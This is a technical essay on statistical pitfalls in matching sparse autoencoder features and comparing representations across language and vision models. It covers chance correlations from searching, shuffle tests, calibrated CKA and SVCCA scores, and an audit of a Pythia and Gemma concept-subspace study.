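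A one-to-one rule gives each feature at most one partner. The greedy version, which *Semantic Convergence* uses, pairs the two most strongly correlated features, sets both aside, and repeats. Early choices can leave later features with poor partners. Suppose feature A1 correlates at 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 correlates at 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. The greedy rule pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm finds the assignment with the highest total, which here pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.6.

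If both SAEs come from the same layer of the same model, a researcher can instead match features by the cosine between their decoder vectors, without running any text through the model. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) uses a more elaborate rule. It represents each feature by the 500 activation vectors on which it fires most strongly, and measures how far one feature's vectors would have to move to match another's.

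The choice of matching rule often makes little difference for SAEs trained on the same layer. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that a many-to-one rule and the Hungarian algorithm picked out almost the same matched features, with 98% overlap. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) ranked several feature-learning methods by consistency and got the same ranking whether it matched features on decoder directions or on average activations over 50,000 images. The rule can matter much more between different models, as it does for the Pythia layers.

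### What the search gains by chance

Suppose a feature is unrelated to all M features in the other SAE. Over n independent observations, its correlation with each of them is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. The highest of M independent standard normal values is about √(2 ln M), so the best candidate has a correlation of about

√(2 ln(M) / n).

For M = 16,384, a common SAE size, the approximate chance correlation is 0.14 with 1,000 observations and 0.44 with 100. These values are slightly too high, since the exact averages for normal data are about 0.13 and 0.39. The size of the SAE has little effect because it enters through a logarithm, but cutting the number of observations to a quarter doubles the chance correlation.

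Tokens from the same text aren't independent, so the number of independent observations, n, is hard to know. For the Pythia models, Lan and colleagues used 30,000 tokens from 100 texts, and each SAE had 32,768 features. The formula gives 0.03 if n is the number of tokens and 0.46 if n is the number of texts. The value for a topic feature, which stays active through a whole text, will be closer to 0.46 than the value for a single-word feature.

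Sparse activations can raise the chance correlation well above the formula's value. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2, and the features that reappeared in nearly every training run fired on 0.44% of tokens on average. Suppose that every feature fires on five out of 1,000 tokens, chosen at random and always at the same strength. Two features that share two of their five tokens have a correlation of 0.40. Only about one pair in 5,000 shares that many by chance, but among 16,384 candidates, usually about three will share that many with a given feature. The best candidate therefore correlates at about 0.40 instead of the formula's 0.14. Requiring a minimum number of active tokens helps. *Semantic Optimal Transport* considers only features with at least 30.

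The gain is even larger if a partner can be a weighted sum of several features, because there are 134 million ways to choose just two features from 16,384. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) studies the highest chance correlation in searches of this kind.

### Scoring the quantity used for matching

Searching for the best matches biases the final score most when the score uses the same similarity measure as the matching. Zhou and Salhan (2025) propose in *Linguistic Universals* to compare language models that were each trained on a single language. They would correlate the models' SAE features over translated sentences, match the features with the Hungarian algorithm, and report the average correlation of the matched pairs.

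Suppose two models are unrelated, and someone matches each of 24 features in one to the best of 16,384 candidates in the other, using 1,000 independent sentences. The average matched correlation will be about 0.13. Shuffling the 24 partners after matching gives scores close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.006. The observed score is about 20 standard deviations above the null average, so p will be as low as the number of shuffles allows. The test violates the exchangeability condition that Gröger and colleagues state, because the observed pairing, unlike the shuffled pairings, was selected for high correlation.

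Zhou and Salhan plan several baselines. One reorders one model's features before matching, which can't affect the score because the Hungarian algorithm will find the same partners under their new labels. Another reorders the sentences, which breaks the correspondence. As long as the matching runs again afterwards, this baseline includes the gain from searching.

A circular analysis can still reach a correct conclusion. Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs from different random seeds (the numbers that determine the starting weights) on a small one-layer model. They matched the features by decoder cosine, then compared the same decoder vectors with SVCCA and got 0.92. The two SAEs clearly did learn similar features, because the matched vectors had an average cosine of 0.9, while the best of 16,384 random directions in the same 1,024-dimensional space would have a cosine of about 0.14. A plain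 shuffle would not have shown this, since it would have given a low p-value even if the features were not similar.

### Matching on activations and scoring decoder weights

In their main experiments, Lan and colleagues matched features by their activations and then scored the similarity of the decoder vectors. This is less circular, because the matching doesn't use the decoder vectors. But activations and decoder vectors both reflect which tokens a feature fires on. Features for "joy" and "delight" fire in similar contexts, where the layer's activations are also similar, so an SAE will tend to give them similar decoder vectors. If this happens in both models, matching features by the tokens they fire on will also line up the decoder vectors.

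A low p-value in this case reflects a real correspondence, so it isn't a false positive. But the correspondence might only be that both models have similar activations on similar tokens, which we would expect from almost any two language models.

The search could also produce a small false correspondence. Any finite sample of text contains accidental correlations between two unrelated networks, and the search tends to pick partners that fit them. This effect is probably small for sparse features, since an overlap on two or three tokens is weak evidence of how the decoder vectors are arranged. With thousands of pairs, though, shuffled scores vary so little that even a small bias could make a result significant.

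Some evidence suggests that matching on activations doesn't guarantee a high score. Lan and colleagues report that pairs with an average activation correlation of 0.6 can have an SVCCA score of only 0.03. They also got very low scores when they compared SAEs from Pythia-70m with SAEs from a copy with random weights (except in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors). If the shared text were enough to produce a high score, this comparison should have produced one. However, only about 1% of the feature pairs passed their filters, and only one of the two models was random. Comparing two random models would better test what the text can produce without training.

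Other evidence suggests that decoder vectors and behaviour are closely linked. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tested whether removing a feature from an image model changes the output in the same way as removing its match from another SAE. A rule based only on the two features' directions mispredicted the outcome for at most 3.4% of matched pairs. This link comes from training. When the study reassigned the encoder vectors, which determine when each feature fires, to different features and left the decoder vectors unchanged, no pair passed the test.

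The objection therefore limits what the result means, but it doesn't make the result an artefact. Lan and colleagues have good evidence that features which fire on the same tokens have similarly arranged decoder vectors in both models. A plain shuffle can't show that the models share anything about emotions beyond this similarity.

### Matching and scoring on different data

When the score uses activations, the simplest remedy is to match the features on half of the texts and compute the score on the other half. Two unrelated features that happened to correlate in the first half will have an average correlation of zero in the second, so a plain shuffle works again if the rows are exchangeable. Each document has to stay in one half, because otherwise neighbouring sentences would end up on both sides.

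This reduces the data available for matching. With half as many observations, the best chance correlation is √2 times higher, rising from 0.14 to 0.20 in the example with 1,000 observations. More features will be matched by chance to the wrong partner, which makes a real correspondence harder to detect.

*Carrying Feature Ablations* uses 4,000 images to train the SAEs, a separate 500 to make predictions about the matched pairs, and another 500 to measure the effects of removing features. It then repeats the measurements on 500 new images. The study matches features by their decoder directions but scores the pairs using the model's output, so the two steps also rely on different quantities. A pair passes if the squared difference between the two effects is at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and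 the number of features. None passed when the study shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random decoder vectors.

Splitting the text doesn't solve the problem when the score uses decoder vectors, because these are the same for both halves. Using sentences as rows avoids the problem, because the subspace spanned by 24 emotion features doesn't depend on their order and so nothing needs matching. But the score then compares the positions of sentences instead of the arrangement of features.

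### Rerunning the matching for every null score

The other main remedy is to include the search in the null distribution:

1. Shuffle the documents in one model's activation table, applying the same order to every feature.
2. Recompute the correlations and match the features with the original rule.
3. Apply the original filters.
4. Compute the score for the pairs that remain.

If the score uses decoder vectors, the shuffled activations only determine the partners, and the decoder vectors themselves don't change.

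*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) uses such a test to compare different ways of extracting features from Reddit posts. Each draw shuffles the activations of one set of features, recomputes all the similarities and reruns the Hungarian algorithm. A real pair counts as a match only if its similarity exceeds a high quantile of the similarities between pairs matched after shuffling. In a comparison of 128 SAE features with 128 clusters from a standard clustering method, 83 had a one-to-one match. The study shuffles each feature separately, which is reasonable for judging individual pairs. A subspace comparison should apply the same shuffle to all of a model's features, because separate shuffles would also destroy the correlations between them.

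The same principle applies to any search. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) looked for the SAE feature whose average activation differed most between two groups of examples. The largest difference was 31.55. The study then randomly reassigned the group labels 200 times and recorded the largest difference each time, which averaged 1.43. The comparison was fair because each null value was also a maximum over all the features.

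Filters also need to be repeated in each null draw. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) repeats its selection procedure in 99 null runs, with the same thresholds and shortlist sizes as the real run. With matched features, however, filtering can change the number of rows. A filter that keeps only pairs whose top tokens share a keyword will keep far fewer pairs in the null draws. Chance scores are higher with fewer rows, so the null distribution would be too high. One solution is to draw random subsets of the real pairs that are as small as the null sets.

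Filters can have a large effect on the score. In the one-layer model, Lan and colleagues matched features on activations and got an SVCCA score of 0.73. After they removed features that responded to full stops and padding tokens, it rose to 0.94. Removing features for seven randomly chosen tokens instead left it at 0.73, so the increase wasn't just from having fewer features. But if a researcher tries several filters and keeps the one that gives the highest score, that choice is also a search and has to be repeated in every null draw.

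Rerunning the matching takes more computation than a plain shuffle. Matching two SAEs of 16,384 features each requires 268 million correlations. A modern graphics card can compute these in seconds, but the Hungarian algorithm can take much longer. If only 24 features need partners, the matching requires fewer than 400,000 correlations, and thousands of draws are practical.

A researcher who makes this correction still needs the control that draws random groups of matched pairs. The same search produced the control's pairs and the concept's pairs, so it inflates both scores, and by similar amounts if the features fire about equally often.

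### How much a matched subset leaves out

A matched comparison covers only the features that have a good partner. Lan and colleagues typically kept about 20% of their pairs, so their overall scores describe a minority of the features. Comparing two SAEs trained on the same model shows roughly how many features any matching is likely to miss.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160m. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random seeds differed. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to match features between the SAEs, first by encoder vectors and then by decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared.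 For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

A chance match would be very unlikely to reach 0.7, since the best of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.16, so the shared features are real matches. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine, and found that about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many unshared features were still easy to interpret, so a researcher can't assume that matching removes only noise.

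Later studies report a wide range of figures. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained SAEs with only 15 features from five seeds. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared SAEs of three sizes. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on a layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in another run.

| Study | Features per SAE | Features matched in another seed |
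|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason* | 15 | 93.3% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 91.8% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 16,384 | about 75% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160m | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

Larger SAEs share fewer features, and Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend when they varied only the size. The rows aren't strictly comparable because the models and matching criteria differ. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) is easier to compare with other studies because it reports both the share of features with a decoder cosine above 0.7 and the share that meet a stricter criterion, that the encoder and decoder matches agree.

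SAEs can also match because they started from the same weights. The developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, told Paulo and Belrose that all its SAEs used the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose think this probably explains some earlier success in matching features between neighbouring layers. *Aligned Training* (2026) also attributes the apparent stability of one type of SAE to shared initialization. A study of consistency should therefore use different seeds and report them.

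Matched features aren't a random sample of all features. In the GPT-2 experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues compared features that reappeared in at least 95% of runs with those that reappeared in at most 5%. The features that seldom reappeared fired less than half as often and mostly responded to surface details. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable features. A matched subset will therefore contain too few features that fire infrequently and respond to surface details.

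However, a feature without a partner can still belong to a subspace that both SAEs share. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that rarely reappeared across runs spanned nearly the same subspace in each run. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a plane. SAEs from different seeds recovered similar subspaces for these features but divided those subspaces into different directions, so individual features reappeared only about 25% of the time. Matching one feature at a time would discard most of these features even though the subspaces they span are similar.

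Discarding features can therefore make two models look either more or less similar than they are. Researchers should report the share of features they discard at each step and how the score changes as they loosen the matching threshold. For example, if the score is 0.8 for the best 5% of pairs but 0.3 for the best 50%, they should report both.

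## Correcting scores for width and for the search over layers

Chance alone could account for most of the drop in score from 0.8 for the best 5% of matched pairs to 0.3 for the best 50%. The larger set has ten times as many rows, so its chance level is much lower. With ten retained directions, unrelated subspaces would have mean canonical correlations of about 0.59 for 24 pairs and 0.17 for 240 pairs.

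The same problem affects any comparison between raw scores computed with different numbers of rows n or retained dimensions k. Gröger and colleagues address it by rescaling each score by its own null distribution. P-values don't solve it, because both scores may have the lowest p-value that the number of shuffles allows.

### The calibrated score

The researcher first shuffles the rows K times and puts the observed score and the K shuffled scores in order. The threshold τ is the score at position (1 − α)(K + 1) from the bottom, rounded up, where α is the significance level. With 999 shuffles and α = 0.05, τ is the 950th of the 1,000 scores. For a similarity score s that can't exceed 1,

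calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if this is negative.

For example, a score of 0.59 with a threshold of 0.45 becomes 0.14/0.55, or about 0.25, which means it is about a quarter of the way from the threshold to perfect similarity. In the opening example, the thresholds would be roughly 0.64 for 24 pairs and 0.20 for 240, so the scores of 0.8 and 0.3 become about 0.44 and 0.13. The corrected scores still fall as the matching loosens, but by less than the raw scores do.

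If a calibrated score is above zero, the observed score ranks among the highest 5%, so its p-value is at most α = 0.05. Unrelated networks therefore get a calibrated score of exactly zero at least 95% of the time, provided the rows are exchangeable.

The formula becomes unstable when τ is close to 1. With a threshold of 0.95, raw scores of 0.96 and 0.97 become 0.2 and 0.4, so a difference of 0.01 in the raw score doubles the result. In the earlier example with twelve month averages as rows, every shuffled score is 1, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Rescaling can't fix this because the raw score doesn't contain the missing information.

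### Other ways to subtract chance

Suppose the shuffled scores behind the 0.59 have a mean of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.012. There are at least four ways to correct for chance:

| Correction | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated score | (0.59 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) | 0.25 |
| Subtract the null mean | 0.59 − 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Subtract the null mean and rescale | (0.59 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43) | 0.28 |
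| z-score | (0.59 − 0.43) / 0.012 | 13 |

Subtracting the mean is simple, but it makes the score for a perfect match depend on the chance level. Two identical networks would score 0.57 here and 0.9 in a comparison with a chance level of 0.1. Rescaling fixes this. The remaining difference is that unrelated networks score above zero about half the time, compared with at most 5% of the time under the calibrated score.

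A z-score divides the excess over chance by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores, which shrinks as the number of rows, n, grows. For the mean squared canonical correlation, this standard deviation is about √2/N when k is small compared with N = n − 1. An excess of 0.10 is therefore about 70 standard deviations with N = 1,000 and about 700 with N = 10,000, even though the networks are no more similar in the second case. A z-score measures the strength of the evidence, as a p-value does, so it can't rank pairs of networks by similarity unless n is the same for all of them.

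Gröger and colleagues compared these four corrections on unrelated tables of increasing width. Every correction except the z-score settled at a suitable baseline for every similarity measure they tried. The z-score gave misleading values when the null distribution was skewed, as it is for CKA in wide layers.

### Width also inflates real similarity

Unrelated networks are the simplest case, but most networks that people compare share something. CKA compares how similar each pair of inputs is in one network with how similar the same pair is in the other. To see what calibration does to CKA when networks share something, suppose two networks have d units each, and every unit in one has a correlation of ρ with its counterpart in the other and none with the remaining units. With unlimited data, their CKA would be ρ².

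With γ = d/N, accidental correlations between units add γ to both the top and the bottom of the fraction that defines CKA. The observed score is then approximately (ρ² + γ)/(1 + γ), and the average shuffled score is γ/(1 + γ). If we use this average as the threshold, the calibrated score is

[(ρ² + γ) − γ] / [(1 + γ) − γ] = ρ².

When ρ = 0.5, the true value is 0.25. If the width grows from a quarter of the number of rows to four times the number of rows, the chance level rises from 0.20 to 0.80 and the raw score rises from 0.40 to 0.85, although the relationship between the networks is the same. The calibrated score is 0.25 at both widths. Gröger and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large width with the number of rows fixed, raw CKA approaches 1 however weak the true relationship.

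Calibration doesn't work this well for every score. Suppose k = 1 and the correlation between the two columns is 0.5. With 10,000 rows, the threshold is about 0.02 and the calibrated score is 0.49. With 25 rows, the threshold is about 0.39 and the calibrated score is 0.18. Calibrated scores from small samples can understate similarity, so it is still better to use the same n for every pair of networks being compared.

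### The search over layers

When comparing two language models, researchers often report the score of the most similar pair of layers. Two 24-layer models have 576 such pairs. If the models are unrelated and the scores are independent and roughly normal, the highest will be about three standard deviations above the chance mean.

Searching over layers raises the expected score more when individual scores vary more. With k = 20 and N = 1,000, the search raises it only from 0.12 to about 0.13, because the mean of 20 canonical correlations varies little. With k = 1 and 100 rows, the search raises it from 0.08 to about 0.33. Real layers resemble their neighbours, so the true increase is smaller in both cases, but it is still largest for small concept subspaces and few rows.

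To correct for it, Gröger and colleagues include the search in the null distribution:

1. Compute the score for every layer pair and record the maximum.
2. Draw one random order of the inputs and apply it to all layers of the second model.
3. Recompute the score for every layer pair and record the new maximum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times.
5. Calculate τ, the p-value and the calibrated score from the observed maximum and the K shuffled maxima.

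Every layer has to get the same shuffle, as in the tests of many concepts, because separate shuffles would make the 576 scores behave more like independent attempts and usually set the threshold too high. Westfall and Young described this approach, called the maxT method, in 1993. Gröger and colleagues extend it to other summaries, such as the average of the best few layer pairs.

Calibrating each layer pair separately does not correct for then taking the highest score. Each of the 576 thresholds lets through 5% of chance scores, so on average about 29 unrelated pairs will exceed their thresholds, and the highest calibrated score will almost always be positive. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this with simulated models of 2 to 128 layers, where each layer was a matrix of random numbers with eight times as many columns as rows. The highest CKA rose with the number of layers, even after they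 calibrated each pair separately, but stayed stable when they calibrated the maximum.

### Tests on simulated and real networks

Gröger and colleagues tested the correction for width on independent random tables with 128 to 4,096 rows and 128 to 2,048 columns, using 200 shuffles and α = 0.05. Some tables were Gaussian and others had more extreme values. Calibrated scores stayed at zero throughout.

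The raw chance scores behaved differently for each member of the CCA family:

- SVCCA hardly changed with width, because k was fixed.
- Projection-weighted CCA approached its maximum once the width reached the number of rows.
- Mean CCA peaked when the width was close to n and then fell roughly as n/d. This is what one would expect if the code averages over all d columns, since at most n − 1 correlations can be above zero.

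In wide layers, a calibrated projection-weighted CCA score of zero is no evidence that two networks differ, because even identical networks could score no higher than the shuffled ones.

They also added a shared signal of one, five or ten dimensions and varied the noise. At high noise, raw scores stayed around 0.4 to 0.6 with no detectable signal left, while calibrated scores fell to nearly zero. Signals spread over more dimensions remained detectable at higher noise. The thresholds were stable from about 50 shuffles, and calibrated scores from about 100 to 200, so Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200. (Low p-values need more.)

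In another simulation, two unrelated random networks processed the same Gaussian noise, and calibrated CKA was again zero. Calibration does not remove all similarity due to shared inputs, however, because real images, unlike random noise, have clusters that a network can preserve. The similarity that Cui and colleagues found between scrambled networks depends on the pairing of the images, so calibration would not remove it.

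The main application was to the Platonic representation hypothesis, the 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues that increasingly capable networks converge towards a shared representation of the world. Part of the evidence is that vision and language models appear more similar as they become more capable. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of such models on 1,024 images with captions, taking the highest score over all layer pairs. They then correlated each similarity measure with the language model's capability.

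| Measure | Model pairs | Correlation with capability, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Linear CKA | 48 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Procrustes similarity | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Procrustes similarity measures how well one table fits the other after rotation. Nearest-neighbour overlap finds the ten items closest to each item in both models and reports the share they have in common. Its chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, whatever the width of the layers, so there is little to correct. (The row for linear CKA with 48 pairs comes from a statistic called the RV coefficient, which equals linear CKA when the columns are centred. The difference between 0.45 and 0.31 therefore comes from the choice of models.)

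SVCCA also lost its apparent trend after calibration, though Gröger and colleagues tested it only on the 48 pairs because it takes a lot of computation. The loss of the trend is surprising if k was the same at every layer, because the threshold would then be nearly constant, and subtracting a constant can't remove a trend unless many scores fall to zero.

After calibration, all 204 pairs were still significantly similar on both CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap, most with the lowest p-value that 500 shuffles allow. Calibration did weaken the evidence that CKA rises with capability, but the correlation was still 0.45. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours, but they found little evidence of convergence in the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

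### Can calibrating the maximum hide a real trend?

Two later papers dispute this conclusion. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, object to the calibration itself. They prove that the average CKA over all shuffles is

√(PR₁ × PR₂) / (n − 1),

where PR₁ and PR₂ are the participation ratios of the two layers, a measure of how many directions the variance covers. The chance level therefore differs between layer pairs, and the highest shuffled score usually comes from the pair with the highest chance level. That may not be the pair with the highest observed score.

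Suppose we compare two layers of a small model with one layer of a vision model. Layer A has an observed score of 0.50 and a chance level of 0.10, while layer B has an observed score of 0.42 and a chance level of 0.40. The maximum observed score is 0.50, but the threshold is about 0.40 because of layer B's high chance level, so the calibrated score is 0.17. In a larger model, layer A rises to 0.55 with the same chance level, and layer B rises to 0.50 with a chance level of 0.48. The calibrated maximum falls to 0.13, even though layer A's score, calibrated alone, would have risen from 0.44 to 0.50.

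Shi and colleagues looked for this effect in four families of language models, comparing each with 17 vision models. They measured the trend within a family as the rank correlation between model size and CKA, averaged over the vision models.

| Language models | Trend in the highest CKA, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
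| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. In all four families, the threshold followed the largest chance level among the layer pairs. Calibrating CKA at the middle or last layer instead of the maximum did not change the trend's sign in any family. The paper concludes that overall convergence remains an open question.

This seems a fair criticism of the calibrated maximum as a measure of similarity, but it doesn't affect the p-value. The false positive rate is still at most 5%, because the observed and shuffled maxima come from the same procedure. The evidence for the trend is also fragile. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, so no trend in those families could have a p-value below 1/6. For BLOOMZ, a different way of scaling the activations changed the middle-layer trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00. Calibrating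 each layer pair before taking the maximum didn't restore the LLaMA-1 trend, though Shi and colleagues had predicted that it would.

Results also conflict on how much calibration changes a version of CKA that uses a formula to subtract the similarity expected by chance. This version's average over all shuffles is zero at every layer, so calibration should change it little. Shi and colleagues found that calibration moved its trend by at most 0.06 in each model family, but Gröger and colleagues found that its correlation with capability fell from 0.65 to −0.01. Part of the difference may arise because Shi and colleagues measured trends within single families, while Gröger and colleagues measured them across three.

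*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) accepts the calibration but disputes the contrast between local and overall similarity. Nearest-neighbour overlap depends on which items are related, whereas CKA depends on how similar they are. To separate this difference from scale, the paper links all the items in each model into a minimum spanning tree, the network with the shortest total length, and counts the links that two models share. This overlap still trended upward after calibration, but the trend weakened for both trees and nearest neighbours when the distances also had to agree.

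You et al. conclude that models converge in their relations at every scale, but much less in distances. However, every minimum spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi et al. found that such links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared, so the tree measure is less independent of nearest-neighbour overlap than it appears.

### Applying the correction to concept subspaces

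Gröger and colleagues compared whole layers but did not test concept subspaces or SAE features. Their proof covers any score and any way of combining scores, so it also applies to both if the rows are exchangeable and every shuffle repeats the whole procedure. In the earlier example of 1,000 sentences from 50 documents, an ordinary shuffle would give networks with nothing in common a calibrated score of about 0.5, so the threshold has to come from a block shuffle.

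The objection by Shi and colleagues matters less for SVCCA with a fixed k. The mean squared canonical correlation over all shuffles is then exactly k/(n − 1) at every layer pair, so no pair dominates the threshold because of its width. The objection applies again if k depends on a variance threshold.

Chance levels also differ between layer pairs when the rows are SAE features, because different layers usually have different numbers of matched features. Suppose k = 5, and one layer pair has 24 matched features while another has 121. Their thresholds are about 0.50 and 0.22. If the highest observed score is 0.60 and comes from the pair with 121 features, calibrating the maximum gives 0.20, whereas calibrating that pair alone would give 0.49. Drawing the same number of features at every layer pair makes the chance levels equal. Features also have no common row order across layers, so the researcher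 can't directly apply one shuffle to every layer. The researcher can instead shuffle the documents before matching, as in the previous section, which affects every layer at once.

For sentences, an easier way to get an effect size is to choose the layer pair on half the documents and calibrate its score on the other half. The search then can't inflate the score, and no other layer influences the threshold.

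Concept subspaces need a second split because projecting the same sentences used to find the subspace can separate the classes even when the data is pure noise. This problem doesn't arise with whole layers. Suppose two networks produce only independent random noise over 4,096 units. A researcher takes 600 sentences, 50 for each month, uses the class means to find an eleven-dimensional month subspace in each network, and projects the same 600 sentences onto it. Each class mean contains a fiftieth of every sentence in its class, so those sentences lie further along it than others do. In 4,096 dimensions, this effect is large enough to make the variance between months in the subspace about 6.8 times the variance within months.

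Both tables therefore separate the months clearly, although neither network represents them. The canonical correlations between the tables are about 6.8/7.8, or 0.87. Shuffling the rows of the finished tables gives a threshold of about 0.13, so two networks of pure noise get a calibrated score of about 0.85. The shuffle does not correct for this because it happens after the researcher has fitted both subspaces to the same month labels. Finding the subspaces with one set of sentences and scoring them on another removes the problem.

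Gröger and colleagues also point out that representational similarity has no true scale to check against. A calibrated score of 0.4 means that the raw score lies 40% of the way from a chosen chance threshold to a perfect match, not that two networks share 40% of their directions or of what they represent.

A researcher can also set the threshold from the scores of matched controls instead of shuffled scores. Suppose the emotion subspaces of two networks score 0.83, the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores is 0.65, and the 95th percentile for other concepts of the same size is 0.80. The calibrated score is 0.51 against the shuffles but only 0.15 against the other concepts. Most of the similarity above chance would then be common to many concepts, and a paper that reported only the 0.51 would not show this.

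## A worked case: concept subspaces in Pythia and Gemma models

The emotion score of 0.83 comes from a paper that Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) first released as *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* and last revised in May 2025, under its current title. The paper is a good one to audit because it gives the number of features and the average shuffled score for each concept. From those two numbers we can work out how many directions the score compares, which the paper doesn't state.

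### How the comparison worked

The emotion comparison sets layer 3 of Pythia-70m against layer 5 of Pythia-160m. EleutherAI, the research group behind the Pythia models, had already trained SAEs on both layers. Lan and colleagues then took these steps:

1. They asked GPT-4 for lists of single-token words related to each concept and removed ambiguous words by hand. The emotion list has 49 words.
2. They used these words to collect a group of features in each model, then matched the two groups by activation correlation.
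3. They dropped matches in which a feature responded to punctuation, spaces or padding, matches whose top tokens had no word in common, and matches with a correlation below 0.1. They also dropped features that shared a partner.
4. They computed the SVCCA score for the decoder vectors of the remaining pairs.

For Google's Gemma models, they compared layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B with layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B in the same way.

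Each score was then tested in two ways. Test 1 shuffles the pairs within a concept 1,000 times. Test 2 compares the concept with randomly selected feature groups of the same size.

| Concept | Pythia: features | Score | Shuffled mean | p | Gemma: features | Score | Shuffled mean | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
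| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 51 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 36 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The p-values are from Test 1. The calendar keywords, such as "day", "week" and "evening", are a subset of the time keywords, so those two rows aren't independent. (Month names have a separate group.)

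### How many directions does the score compare?

The shuffled means fall as the groups get larger, as expected, and they also depend on the retained dimension k. Here are the reported means for six of the groups, next to the chance means for one, two and ten directions.

| Group | Features | Reported shuffled mean | Chance, k = 1 | Chance, k = 2 | Chance, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, Pythia | 228 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
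| Calendar, Pythia | 126 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Nature, Gemma | 51 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| People and roles, Gemma | 36 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Emotions, Pythia | 24 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Countries, Gemma | 21 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

The reported means match the chance level for k = 1, or one direction per model. In all twelve groups, they are within 0.02 of √(2/(πn)), the average absolute correlation between two unrelated columns with n rows. Even two directions per model would give a clearly higher chance level.

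The whole-layer comparisons fit the same pattern. Lan and colleagues compared Gemma-1-2B with its instruction-tuned version and kept about half of the 16,384 feature pairs. Random pairings scored 0.008 on average. For that many rows, the chance mean is about 0.009 with one direction and 0.03 with ten.

Suppose the code instead correlated each of the first ten principal components in one model with the same-numbered component in the other, then averaged the absolute values. The shuffled mean would still be about √(2/(πn)), but the shuffled scores would vary much less. Gemma's score of 0.39 for countries would be about five standard deviations above the mean, and p would be close to zero. The reported p is 0.07, which is close to the p-value of about 0.08 for a single correlation of 0.39 with 21 rows.

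So the score probably compares one leading direction per model. The paper's description of SVCCA is evidence against this inference, because it mentions averaging several correlations. The paper's code would settle the question.

### What 0.83 means if k is 1

With one direction per model, CCA has no combinations of directions to optimize, so the score is the absolute correlation between the 24 features' positions along their direction of greatest variance in Pythia-70m and their positions along the corresponding direction in Pythia-160m. A correlation of 0.83 means the two sets of positions share 69% of their variance.

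This makes the correlation of 0.83 much less likely to be a chance alignment than it would be with a large k, and the correlation is not an artefact of CCA's search. For normally distributed data, two unrelated columns of 24 numbers would correlate this strongly less than once in a million tries.

But it also describes much less of the emotion subspace. Twenty-four centred vectors can span 23 dimensions, and the score depends on only one of them. Two models could have a score of 0.83 and still arrange their emotion features completely differently in the other 22.

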